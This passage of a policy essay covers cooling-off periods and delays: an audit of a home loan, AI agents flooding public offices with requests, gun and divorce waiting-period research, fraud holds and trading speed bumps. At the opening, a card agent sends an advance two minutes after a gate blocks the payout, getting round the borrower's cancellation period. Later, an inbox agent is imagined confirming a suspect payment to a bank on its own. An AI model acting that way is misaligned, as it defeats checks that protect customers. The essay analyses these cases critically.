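| 4 | 24 Dec, 14:12 | Card agent | Sends the borrower $40,000 as a "courtesy advance" | Receiving bank's record |
| 5 | 29 Dec, 05:00:04 | Borrower and husband | Sign that they have not cancelled | Two timestamps, both 05:00:05 |
| 6 | 29 Dec, 05:00:12 | Gate | Pays out $40,000, which clears the advance | None |

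The gate paid out the loan twelve seconds after midnight in New York, so an auditor who compared only the first and last entries would pass it.

Entry 4 is the most serious problem. Two minutes after the gate blocked the payment, another agent sent the borrower an advance of the same amount, which was later repaid from the loan. In effect, the borrower had the loan money on Christmas Eve. The bank may argue that the advance was a separate product, so the auditor should ask how many customers who were not waiting for a home loan also received one.

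Entry 2 supports the husband's complaint, because nothing shows that the email to him arrived. If he didn't get the notice some other way, the three days never began, and even the payment on the 29th was too early.

The man and his wife signed their statements in the same second, four seconds after midnight, and neither statement contains a code from after the period ended. This weakens the argument the bank will make from entry 5, that a man who signed that he had not cancelled must have known that he could. The auditor should find out who could use his signing key that night, and whether anyone opened the statement before signing it. She should also search the bank's other home loans for advances that followed a refusal.

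## When agents file faster than people can answer

An AI agent can send a government office sixty records requests in one morning without breaking any rule about timing. The office is the one that has to meet a deadline, and each request starts a new one. Even if the agent observed every waiting period and kept a flawless log, the office would still fall behind.

Writing a records request used to take an evening and some knowledge of procedure, which kept the numbers down. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states ration demand through processes that are hard to use, often deliberately. An agent removes most of the effort of asking, but the office still has to find the records and black out private details. The consequences depend on the kind of filing.

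| Filing | Time allowed for the answer | What happens when too many arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Request for US federal records | 20 working days | The agency answers late, and requesters may sue |
| Personal data request under EU law | One month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests | The company breaks the law even if it answers everybody eventually |
| Objection to a building plan | In England, usually eight weeks to decide the whole application | Planners have more to read in the same eight weeks |
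| Complaint to an ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints | Often a target, with no legal deadline | Everyone in the queue waits longer |
| Lawsuit | In US federal courts, usually 21 days for the defendant to respond | A defendant who does not respond can lose by default |

With lawsuits, the overloaded party may be one person. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns about debt-collection firms using AI to file suits in bulk. A handful of these firms bring most of the predatory suits that aim to win by default. Each defendant has only one suit to answer, but many don't know how, so a firm that files 5,000 suits in a day can win a large share of them before a judge has considered whether the defendants owe the money.

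### A queue that fails late

Suppose an office can answer 50 requests a day and receives 60. It starts with an empty queue, takes requests in order and has 20 working days to answer each one. After 20 working days it has 200 unanswered requests. It hasn't missed a deadline yet, because it can answer those 200 requests in four days.

The office starts missing deadlines once the backlog exceeds the number of requests it can close in 20 days, which is 1,000. The time this takes is

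`deadline × capacity ÷ (arrivals − capacity) = 20 × 50 ÷ 10 = 100 days`

By the end of day 101, the office has received 6,060 requests, all due by the end of day 121. It has closed 6,050 by the end of day 121, so ten are late.

| Day received | Day the office answers the last of them | Late answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 0 of 60 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 of 60 |
| 101 | 122 | 10 of 60 |
| 106 | 128 | 60 of 60 |
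| 250 | 300 | 60 of 60 |

The office meets every deadline for more than five months, then within about a week starts to miss all of them. A manager who watches only the percentage of late answers gets almost no warning. The manager would see the problem months earlier by dividing the number of open requests by the number the office closes in a day.

A single user with an agent could easily send ten extra requests a day. Longer requests also create a backlog. If the average request takes a fifth more time to read and clarify, the office closes only about 42 a day and falls behind even if only 50 arrive.

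### How much of the rise is due to AI

US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million records requests in fiscal year 2025, up by a million from a decade earlier, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. AI can't explain all of that delay, because agencies also had fewer resources to answer requests.

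David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had written all or part of at least 29% of the department's requests in July, up from almost none before 2025 (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review). Some of the people who used AI would have sent a request anyway, so the 29% doesn't measure how many requests AI added.

AI's role is also uncertain in Britain. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, describes a poll by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, in which about 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI prompted them to. But the ICO's director for freedom of information told members of parliament that he couldn't say definitively that AI was behind the large rise in complaints to his office. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні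 служби своїми запитами*, reports that complaints to the UK housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and that those to the CFPB grew fivefold.

The most detailed data come from American federal courts. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people without lawyers filed about 23,000 new suits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that such suits had risen from 11% to 16.8% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The number of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in the first 180 days of these suits had grown by 158%. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise that persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

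Georgetown Law objects that the growth began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement also push people into court. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. They ran 1,600 complaints through an AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. If 18% of the 2025 suits by people without lawyers contained AI text, that would be about 7,500 suits, less than half of the 18,500-suit rise over the old average. AI's effect could be larger, because detectors often miss reworded text and a chatbot may persuade somebody to sue without writing the complaint. But other causes could still explain much of the increase.

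The widest survey, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), covers 84 surges in 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Only 25 of the 84 have figures over time, and some of those figures started climbing before ChatGPT was released. The strain so far is moderate. In almost every case a person had AI write the text and then submitted it by hand, so the surge from agents that file by themselves has probably yet to come. Some people are already building such agents. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes making one to email document requests to the European Commission, which by his account often ignores requests for months or years.

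### What happened when arXiv limited submissions

Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, much as wages once limited how many calls debt collectors made. Monthly submissions doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation.

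The preprint server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, faster than the roughly 3% a month that would double submissions in two years. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the author cap, but there is no sign of a fall.

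The design of the limit helps explain this. It applies to whoever submits the paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. The limit also doesn't cap the total number of papers. If 21,076 people submitted two papers each, they would match October's record, and AI can increase the number of people who have a paper to submit.

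The limit may still divide the moderators' time more fairly, by stopping one person from sending thirty papers. But it holds back researchers who really do work faster with AI. Avasthi (2026) complains that even rejected papers count toward the limit, and that arXiv has limited the flow of science to what its volunteers have time to handle.

### Remedies and their costs

Public offices have a harder problem than arXiv because they generally can't turn away a valid request. Providers could slow their agents down, but an office can't count on every provider to do so.

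**Rate limits** are quick to introduce, but they work badly against a filer who spreads requests across many offices. Newsroom America reports that SmartProcure and Pursuit, two companies that gather public records for businesses that sell to governments, each send about 180,000 requests a year. At that rate, either company could send one request a quarter to 45,000 different offices. No office would receive two in a month from the same company, yet the clerk of a town of 660 people, who also handles its budget and tax disputes, would have to answer every request the town received. A national limit would restrict the companies, but it would also stop a journalist who needs the same figures from thirty police forces. Schmitz and colleagues add that rate limits do little about requests that are longer rather than more numerous.

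**Fees** grow with the number of requests. At $10 each, 180,000 requests would cost a company $1.8 million a year, while a resident with one question would pay $10. The company might pay if the records are worth more than that to its customers, while a resident living on benefits might give up. Making the first few requests to each office free would protect the resident, but it would also exempt a company that sends each office four a year. US federal law already lets agencies charge commercial requesters more. This targets companies better, but it depends on requesters being honest about their purpose. A substantial fee also doesn't always deter people. Suits by people without lawyers rose despite the $405 federal filing fee, though courts can waive it for those who can't afford it.

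**Longer deadlines** give an office more time without adding capacity. If the example office had 30 working days instead of 20, its first late answer would come on day 181 instead of day 121. That helps if the surge is temporary, since the office can work off its backlog once fewer than 50 requests a day arrive. If the surge continues, the office still starts missing deadlines, twelve weeks later, and everyone waits longer in the meantime, including people who wrote their own requests.

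An office can't grant itself the extra time. The December edition of Miller's *Freedom of Information in the news* (2026) reports that the ICO took enforcement action against a council over its backlog, and that another public body received a reprimand for "suspending" a requester's rights. A longer deadline makes much more sense for a debtor facing a lawsuit, who has only one claim to answer and might be able to find advice in two more weeks.

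**Identity checks** make the other measures harder to evade, because without them an agent can easily file under a hundred invented names. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, so that software can enforce a per-person limit. This would shut out people without the right documents, and it could frighten off an employee who wants records about her employer. It also wouldn't help when 10,000 real people each have an agent.

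**Answering with the office's own agents** adds capacity. The example office has to close 60 requests a day, a fifth more than now, to stop its backlog growing. To also clear 1,000 old requests in 100 working days, it has to close 70 a day. US agencies are already trying this. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool as part of a wider move to automate redactions. The health department is also testing AI, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

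According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article, using AI is low-risk for acknowledging requests and removing duplicate documents, but high-risk for the decisions at the core of the law. An office whose software wrongly withholds records can meet every deadline and still defeat the purpose of the request. The office may not even save work, because the requester's agent can appeal each refusal within seconds and start another deadline.

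Some offices could also reduce the benefit of filing in bulk. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* discusses AI tools that generate planning objections, and warns against systems that treat the number of submissions as a measure of how strongly people feel. If planners answered each distinct argument once, hundreds of objections making the same point about parking would achieve no more than one. A person or software would still have to check each objection for new arguments, and local residents may feel that nobody counted their opposition.

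### People who could not file without AI

Some of the extra requests come from people who used to find filing too difficult. For somebody who can't afford a lawyer, templates and AI tools are "often the difference between being heard and being dismissed outright", according to *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* in Law & Inequality. Suppose six of the ten extra requests a day in the example come from residents who could not have written one before. A barrier that brought the office back to 50 requests a day and deterred all of these residents would block about 1,500 of their requests in a 250-day working year. The office's statistics would still improve, because nobody counts the requests that people give up on.

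Access to a court is less useful if the case is hopeless, and Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Georgetown Law reads the same study more hopefully, because these litigants now lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more. A low success rate is a weak reason to keep them out of court, since they rarely won before AI either.

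A ban on AI-written requests would hurt these people most. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the better approach of treating AI like any other technology. A request that meets the ordinary legal requirements is valid even if a chatbot wrote it and cited a case that doesn't exist. The office may consider refusing requests that are excessively burdensome, repeat earlier ones, aim only to disrupt its work or belong to a high-volume campaign. This means that one resident's clumsy letter gets an answer while three hundred coordinated ones may not, but staff have to spend time telling them apart.

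An agent can help even more when a debtor faces a default judgment. It can read the claim, work out the deadline and draft a response that night. A court that refused all AI-written documents would take that help away from her, while the firm suing her could still have a lawyer sign whatever its software produced.

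## What waiting periods do to human decisions

Extra time clearly helps a debtor who uses it to find advice. The benefit is less clear when the time is meant for reconsidering, as when a borrower has three days to cancel a home loan. The best evidence comes from places that introduced waiting periods at different times, and most of it concerns handguns and divorce.

### Handgun purchases

Some American states make handgun buyers wait before they can take the gun home, typically for two to seven days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years. If gun homicides fell by 20% in the adopting states and by 4% in the others, the method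 would credit the wait with a fall of about 17%, because 0.80 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.83. Simplified, their equation is:

`log(death rate) = state + year + β × wait + γ × background check + other factors + error`

The state term controls for lasting differences between states, and the year term controls for nationwide changes from year to year, so β measures what changes when a waiting period begins or ends. Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The suicide result disappeared when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

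A state might adopt a wait just as something else is changing its murder rate. The Brady Act partly avoids this problem because it was a federal law that imposed new five-day waits on 19 states between February 1994 and November 1998. The researchers again found 17% fewer gun homicides under these waits, and 6% fewer gun suicides. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so killers do not seem to have switched weapons. But the Act also required background checks, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the wait. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not control for everything that changed at different speeds in different states, such as policing and drug use.

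Other studies find much smaller effects on homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found no statistically significant change in homicides, but it did find 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides, with no significant rise in suicides by other means. An earlier draft, which used data from 1990 to 2013, explains why a wait might affect suicide more. Some people attempt suicide within hours of first thinking of it, and many of the guns they use were bought recently. The impulse often passes, and most people who survive a near-lethal attempt later die of something else. Most criminals, however, say they got their guns by theft, from family or friends, or through private sales, which a wait at the gun shop would not delay.

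That makes 17% look high. If waits worked only by stopping people from killing with a gun they had just bought from a dealer, such killings would have to make up at least a sixth of all gun homicides. Waits could also discourage some people from buying a gun, which would leave fewer guns available in later quarrels. The draft may understate this effect, because it controls for accidental gun deaths as a rough measure of how many guns people have. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) found some evidence of this effect. During a six-month national surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013, handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchases, probably because fewer people bought on impulse. Homicide rates in those states were also 2% lower by comparison.

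States often pass several gun laws together, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated the effects of ten laws jointly. Its 95% range for the effect of waiting periods on gun homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the 17% fall. The analysis assumed from the start, based on a survey of experts, that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, and this pulls the estimates somewhat toward zero. The best estimates were a 5% fall in all gun deaths, but only a 2% fall in gun suicides and a 1% fall in gun homicides. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths, so the three figures can't all be right, which shows how imprecise such estimates are.

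The largest recent estimate for suicide comes from Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*. Using county data, they found 12% fewer gun suicides, or 0.92 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, and a larger reduction for each extra day of waiting. Some of their other results call for caution:

- They report a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. If white people made up 70% of the population, that alone would lower the overall rate by about ten, not by 0.92.
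- After states repealed their waits, suicides without guns rose by 12.6%, far more than the 4.5% rise in gun suicides. A gun law should not have that effect, so something else was probably changing in those states.
- Their figure of about 3,000 deaths prevented each year seems to apply the 0.92 to the whole country, including states that have no wait.

A waiting period also reduces suicides less where people can easily get a gun nearby without one. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

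| Study | Years | Homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all changes | 1970–2014 | 17% fewer with guns | 7–11% fewer |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act | 1990–1998 | 17% fewer with guns | 6% fewer |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | No significant change | 2–5% fewer |
| Koenig and Schindler | 2012–2013 | 2% fewer | Not covered |
| Schell and colleagues | 1979–2019 | 1% fewer with guns (13% fewer to 14% more) | 2% fewer (9% fewer to 6% more) |
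| Arnold and Priestley, in ICPSR | Not given | Not covered | About 5% fewer |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | Not covered | 12% fewer |

The research organisation RAND (2026) has reviewed this literature for a decade, and its final scheduled edition draws on 207 studies. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. "Moderate" and "limited" describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Oddly, the evidence is stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, though a gun law should affect gun homicides first.

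Waits therefore probably prevent a few percent of gun suicides, but their effect on homicide is uncertain. The 17% figure is the highest of these estimates, which matters if it is cited to support a wait for something else.

### Divorce in South Korea

Until 2005, a Korean couple who agreed to divorce could do so within a day. That March, the family court in Seoul introduced a one-week wait, which it later extended to three weeks. By May 2008, 46 of the country's 54 courts had adopted a wait. In June 2008, a national law set it at three months for couples with minor children and one month for others, with exceptions for cases such as domestic violence.

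*The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) compared courts that adopted a waiting period at different times. Divorces fell significantly, but filings did not. An earlier draft, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), explains that if the wait only made divorce more troublesome, fewer couples would file. If as many file but fewer go through with it, some have changed their minds, either because they learned something new or because they had assumed that their feelings during a bad week would last, a tendency economists call "projection bias".

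Lee favours projection bias, partly because the effect was large in summer and absent in winter. Couples presumably learn as much about each other in winter as in summer, but may be more impulsive at some times of year. This seasonal pattern is suggestive at best. Wie and Kim (*Between Calm and Passion*, 2015) found that the wait led more couples to cancel their filings, which is more direct evidence that people reconsidered.

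Lee's draft estimates that divorces fell by about 4.7%, and by about 20% under the longer national wait. The 20% may mostly reflect postponed divorces, because the data end about six months after the national law began. If half of the couples had minor children and the law lengthened their wait by ten weeks, about 19% of divorces over a 26-week period would move past the end of the data even if nobody changed their mind (0.5 × 10 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.19). The 4.7% is more trustworthy because part of the fall persisted more than seven months after courts adopted the wait, by which time merely postponed divorces should have gone through.

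If the 4.7% figure is right, 47 of every 1,000 couples stay married and the other 953 wait for a divorce they still want. Divorce statistics can't show whether the 47 were glad they stayed married. Waiting three weeks is a small burden for the others, but some places require much longer. Wong (2021) found in *Can’t Wait Any Longer?* that when states cut their waiting periods to eighteen months or less, remarriage rose among older people and fell among younger ones. Wong argues that a long wait may harm older women who depend on remarriage to recover from the cost of a divorce.

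### Cancellation rights that few buyers use

American law gives buyers three days to cancel many contracts, including most door-to-door sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must offer this right, and they reported that few customers use it. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. Only five sellers reported that more than 10% of their customers cancelled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014).

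These are sellers' own reports, and sellers chose whether to mention the right. Those who did may have differed in other ways, such as by selling things that people more often regret buying. The survey therefore doesn't prove that telling buyers about the right causes the extra cancellations, though telling them seems likely to contribute.

Low use also doesn't prove that the right is worthless. In Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that sellers may be offering better deals so that buyers don't want to back out. His article was more doubtful, arguing that cancellations were probably too rare to deter high-pressure selling, even where sellers told buyers about the right. Still, more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered a question about the right's cost said it had cost them little or nothing.

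Buyers fail to cancel for several reasons. Sovern told the Inquirer that they often don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* considers the psychology of the sale itself, including reciprocation and consistency. A buyer may feel she owes the salesman something for offering her a way out, or may want to stand by what she signed.

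Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research in which people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

### What happens if the person does nothing

Waiting periods differ in what happens when a person does nothing. A handgun buyer who does nothing after ordering the gun doesn't get it. In at least some states, the dealer completes the sale and the buyer has to come back for the gun when the wait is over. After a door-to-door sale, the purchase stands unless the customer cancels it.

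A compulsory wait is likely to have larger effects than a cooling-off right because it applies to everyone, including people who never read the notice, and the buyer must act again to get the gun. A cooling-off right helps only people who remember to use it.

The studies fit this explanation but do not establish it. People may buy a gun or file for divorce in great distress, which is less true of joining a gym. Researchers measured deaths and divorces to study the compulsory waits, but relied on sellers' reports of cancellations to study the optional right. The gap between the two effects may also be modest, since some sellers reported cancellation rates above 1% and the Korean wait prevented about 4.7% of divorces. None of these studies compared buyers who had a compulsory wait with buyers who had a right to cancel the same purchase. Harrison's 30% comes closest to such a comparison, because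 it suggests that some people respond only when asked.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the wait itself. In *Waiting to Choose* (2022), Imas, Kuhn and Mironova separated when people learned their options from when they chose. In several experiments, including one in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people who had to wait before choosing were more willing to give up a smaller, earlier reward for a larger, later one. The wait came before they had committed to anything, so nobody had to reverse a decision or back out of a deal with a salesperson.

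Under the three-day rule for home loans, a borrower who does nothing still gets the loan. For her, the rule works more like the right to cancel the purchase of a vacuum cleaner than like a handgun waiting period, and the gun studies provide little evidence about whether it changes her mind. If a bank asks every borrower to sign a statement that she has not cancelled, the process comes closer to requiring a second decision, because the bank may not release the money until she signs.

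### Impulses and mistakes when an agent acts

Suppose a woman argues with her family at midnight and tells her agent to book her a €3,000 solo holiday. Waiting until morning might help her, as waiting periods help some gun buyers. But if the agent holds the booking overnight and then completes it, the wait only delays the purchase, because she never has to decide again.

The agent should therefore ask her in the morning, and what happens if she doesn't answer matters too. Suppose principals place 1,000 such late-night orders and regret 100 of them by the next day.

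| After the wait, the agent | Regretted orders stopped | Wanted orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Places the order unless the principal cancels, and one in ten of those with regrets remembers to | 10 | 0 |
| Drops the order unless the principal confirms, and 5% of those who still want it forget to | 100 | 45 |

Requiring confirmation stops 90 more regretted orders but also loses 45 wanted ones. It is the better rule if a regretted order does more than half as much harm as losing a wanted one. That is probably true of a non-refundable holiday, but not of a prescription that runs out tomorrow.

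An agent can also make a wait easier to avoid. Having to travel fifty miles is an obstacle to a person who wants a gun tonight, but an agent looking for an online service can compare every seller in a few seconds and choose one that has no wait. If its principal has told it to be quick, it may do so without her learning that she could have had time to think. Waiting periods could therefore have smaller effects on purchases that agents can move elsewhere than they had in the gun studies.

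An agent's errors do not fade with time. If an agent misreads an order for one self-heating mug as an order for 100, the order will still be for 100 after three days. A delay helps only if somebody checks the order or new information arrives, such as a delivery quote for a pallet. The principal is usually the best person to check, because she knows what she asked for. Sovern's survey suggests that a standard written notice is not enough, so the message should give the quantity and total price and ask her to confirm them. A second AI model could also check, but it may make the same mistake if it reads the same ambiguous instruction. A simple program that compares the order with her previous purchases would probably be better at catching this error.

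**Deception of the agent.** Suppose a fraudster emails a company a false invoice that looks like one from its regular supplier, and the agent schedules the payment. The finance manager hasn't been deceived, so she could catch the fraud during a delay. But if she sees only a summary that reads "monthly payment to usual supplier", she would be misled too. She needs to see the account number and whether it has changed. Somebody should then phone the supplier on a number the company already had. An agent that called a new number given in the email would reach the fraudster.

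**Deception of the principal.** Asking the principal to confirm does little good when she has been deceived. Suppose a caller claiming to be from her bank's fraud department persuades her that her savings are in danger, and she tells her agent to move them to a "safe" account. When the agent asks the next morning whether she is sure, she says yes, perhaps with the caller still advising her. A longer wait may give her time to mention the transfer to her daughter, but she can't rely on that. Someone the fraudster has not reached has to review the payment.

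Since October 2024, British law has let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while it investigates. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay. Unlike a waiting period for handguns, the hold applies only to suspicious payments, so it does not delay ordinary payments such as rent. Because it depends entirely on the bank's suspicion, a fraudulent payment that looks normal still goes through at the usual speed.

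A bank can easily overstate what such holds achieve by counting every held payment that the customer then abandons as fraud prevented. That count will include customers who paid an honest bill some other way and victims whom the fraudster moved to another bank. A better test would compare payments that scored just high enough on the bank's fraud model to be held with payments that scored just below, and count the customers in each group who later reported a loss.

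Agents may make suspicious payments harder for banks to detect. A frightened customer may hesitate, mistype the account number or stay on the phone while she pays, and a bank can look for these signs. Her agent enters the details in the same way whether it is paying a fraudster or her landlord. The agent's provider could help by warning the bank when an instruction resembles a known scam, though this would mean sharing part of a private conversation.

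The bank's investigation also depends on who answers its questions. If it holds the payment and messages the customer, the agent that manages her inbox may reply within a second that the payment is genuine, because she told it to pay. The bank would then release the money with nearly all of the 72 hours unused. The bank should speak to her in person and ask how she got the account number, rather than whether she wants to pay.

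## What imposed delay does to automated systems

A trading program has no impulse that a delay could let pass, so a delay can only help in other ways. Stock exchanges, investment funds, blockchains and regulators have tried delays on software or in very fast markets, with mixed results. The delays mostly helped when someone or something used the extra time, as when a program corrected an out-of-date price. They did little when everyone waited equally and nothing happened in the meantime, and they did harm when people could see the delay coming and act first, or when it also held up a repair.

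Most of these systems followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so the evidence is more useful for judging how a delay changes incentives than for predicting what an agent would decide during one.

### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

The US stock exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The coil is a defence against latency arbitrage, in which a fast trader sees a price change on one exchange and trades at the old price on another before anyone can correct it. The losers are often market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the spread between the two prices. Market makers that expect such losses offer everybody worse prices.

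Besides the coil, IEX's defence relies on software that watches prices on other exchanges through connections that bypass it, as the appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. When the software detects that a price is about to move, it can cancel or reprice orders that would otherwise be out of date.

Suppose a share's price changes on another exchange. The times in the table are invented, but actual messages take 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey.

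| Microseconds after the price change | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| A fast trader's order reaches IEX's trading system | 205 | 555 |
| The market maker's correction reaches it | 210 | 560 |
| IEX's own software corrects the price | 250 | 250 |

Without the coil, the trader wins by five microseconds. Adding only the coil would not change that, because it would delay the market maker's correction by the same amount. The software alone would be too slow, but it can correct the price in time if the coil holds up the trader's order.

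A laboratory experiment, *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), also suggests that an equal delay achieves little by itself. When the experimenters delayed everyone, participants invested as much in speed as they did with no delay.

IEX's software acts only in very brief moments. In an earlier case about shares, IEX showed that 24% of its trading took place during the 0.007% of the day when the software detected an unstable price, or about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. An ordinary investor's order would arrive then only by chance, so the delay costs her almost nothing.

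The effect on the wider market is harder to measure. IEX had already used the coil as a private trading venue. When it became a national exchange in 2016, it moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order by symbol. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used this order to compare shares that had moved with those still waiting. On average, trading costs fell, as did market makers' losses to faster traders, but results were mixed on how well prices reflected new information. Other exchanges also had to start respecting IEX's best prices at that point, so the coil may not explain all of the improvement.

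Zhu (2022), in *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, also found improvements after IEX joined. A nearly identical delay at NYSE American made little difference to the market, although it benefited that exchange's designated market makers. Zhu attributes this to subtle design differences. The exchanges' computers are also in different places, which matters when a message's journey takes less than a thousandth of a second. A regulator that copied only the 350-microsecond delay could therefore get a different result.

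IEX has since extended its model to options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Citadel Securities, a large high-speed trading firm, went to court to stop it and lost in May 2026. The court considered only whether the regulator had substantial evidence and acted reasonably, so its ruling doesn't show that options traders will get better prices. The new exchange opened on 2 October, according to OCC (2026), which clears its trades. It is too early to know how well the delay works there.

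Some exchanges delay only certain orders, usually those that accept a price someone else has offered, so market makers can correct their prices without waiting. Le Moign (2024) found in *Securing Passive Liquidity* that such a delay on the European exchange Eurex improved liquidity, meaning traders could buy and sell more easily without moving the price. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays also improved liquidity on Betfair, a betting exchange where customers bet against each other.

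A selective delay can also favour the wrong people. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed some orders by a random amount but let traders pay for a type of order that skipped the wait. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers profited at the expense of slower ones and of the market as a whole. Some researchers who have studied Alpha disagree, but selling exemptions from a delay clearly gives the exchange a reason to keep the delay unpleasant for traders who don't buy one.

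### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose ten equally fast firms react to the same news. One is a market maker with an old price to correct, and the other nine want to trade at that price before the market maker can change it. Chance decides whose message arrives first, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten, or (N − 1)/N of the time with N firms. Each firm would pay a lot to be a microsecond faster.

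Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders in short batches, such as a tenth of a second, and match each batch at a single price. If news raises the value of a share from £10.00 to £10.02, a market maker still offering it at £10.00 usually has time to cancel before the batch closes. If it doesn't cancel, other traders who want the share have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.02. Speed still matters for news that arrives just before a batch closes, but that is a small part of the day.

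To find out how much these races cost, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who won a race but not who lost it, or even that there was a race. The messages showed:

- 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies;
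- a typical winning margin of 5 to 10 microseconds;
- about 22% of trading volume in those shares taking place in races;
- average winnings of about £2 a race.

The small profits from each race to trade first add up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, according to "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'". The paper also calculates that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, assuming that market makers passed on everything they saved. The 17% comes from dividing race profits, which were about 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races, by the average spread, which was a little over 0.03%.

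Taiwan provides a more direct test, although it removed a delay instead of imposing one. Its stock exchange matched orders in five-second batches until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) examines the exchange's 100 largest shares. Costs in the table are in hundredths of a percent of the share price.

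| | Five-second batches | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders | 4.66 | 8.43 |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | 17.73 | 15.07 |
| Total cost to the investor | 22.4 | 23.5 |

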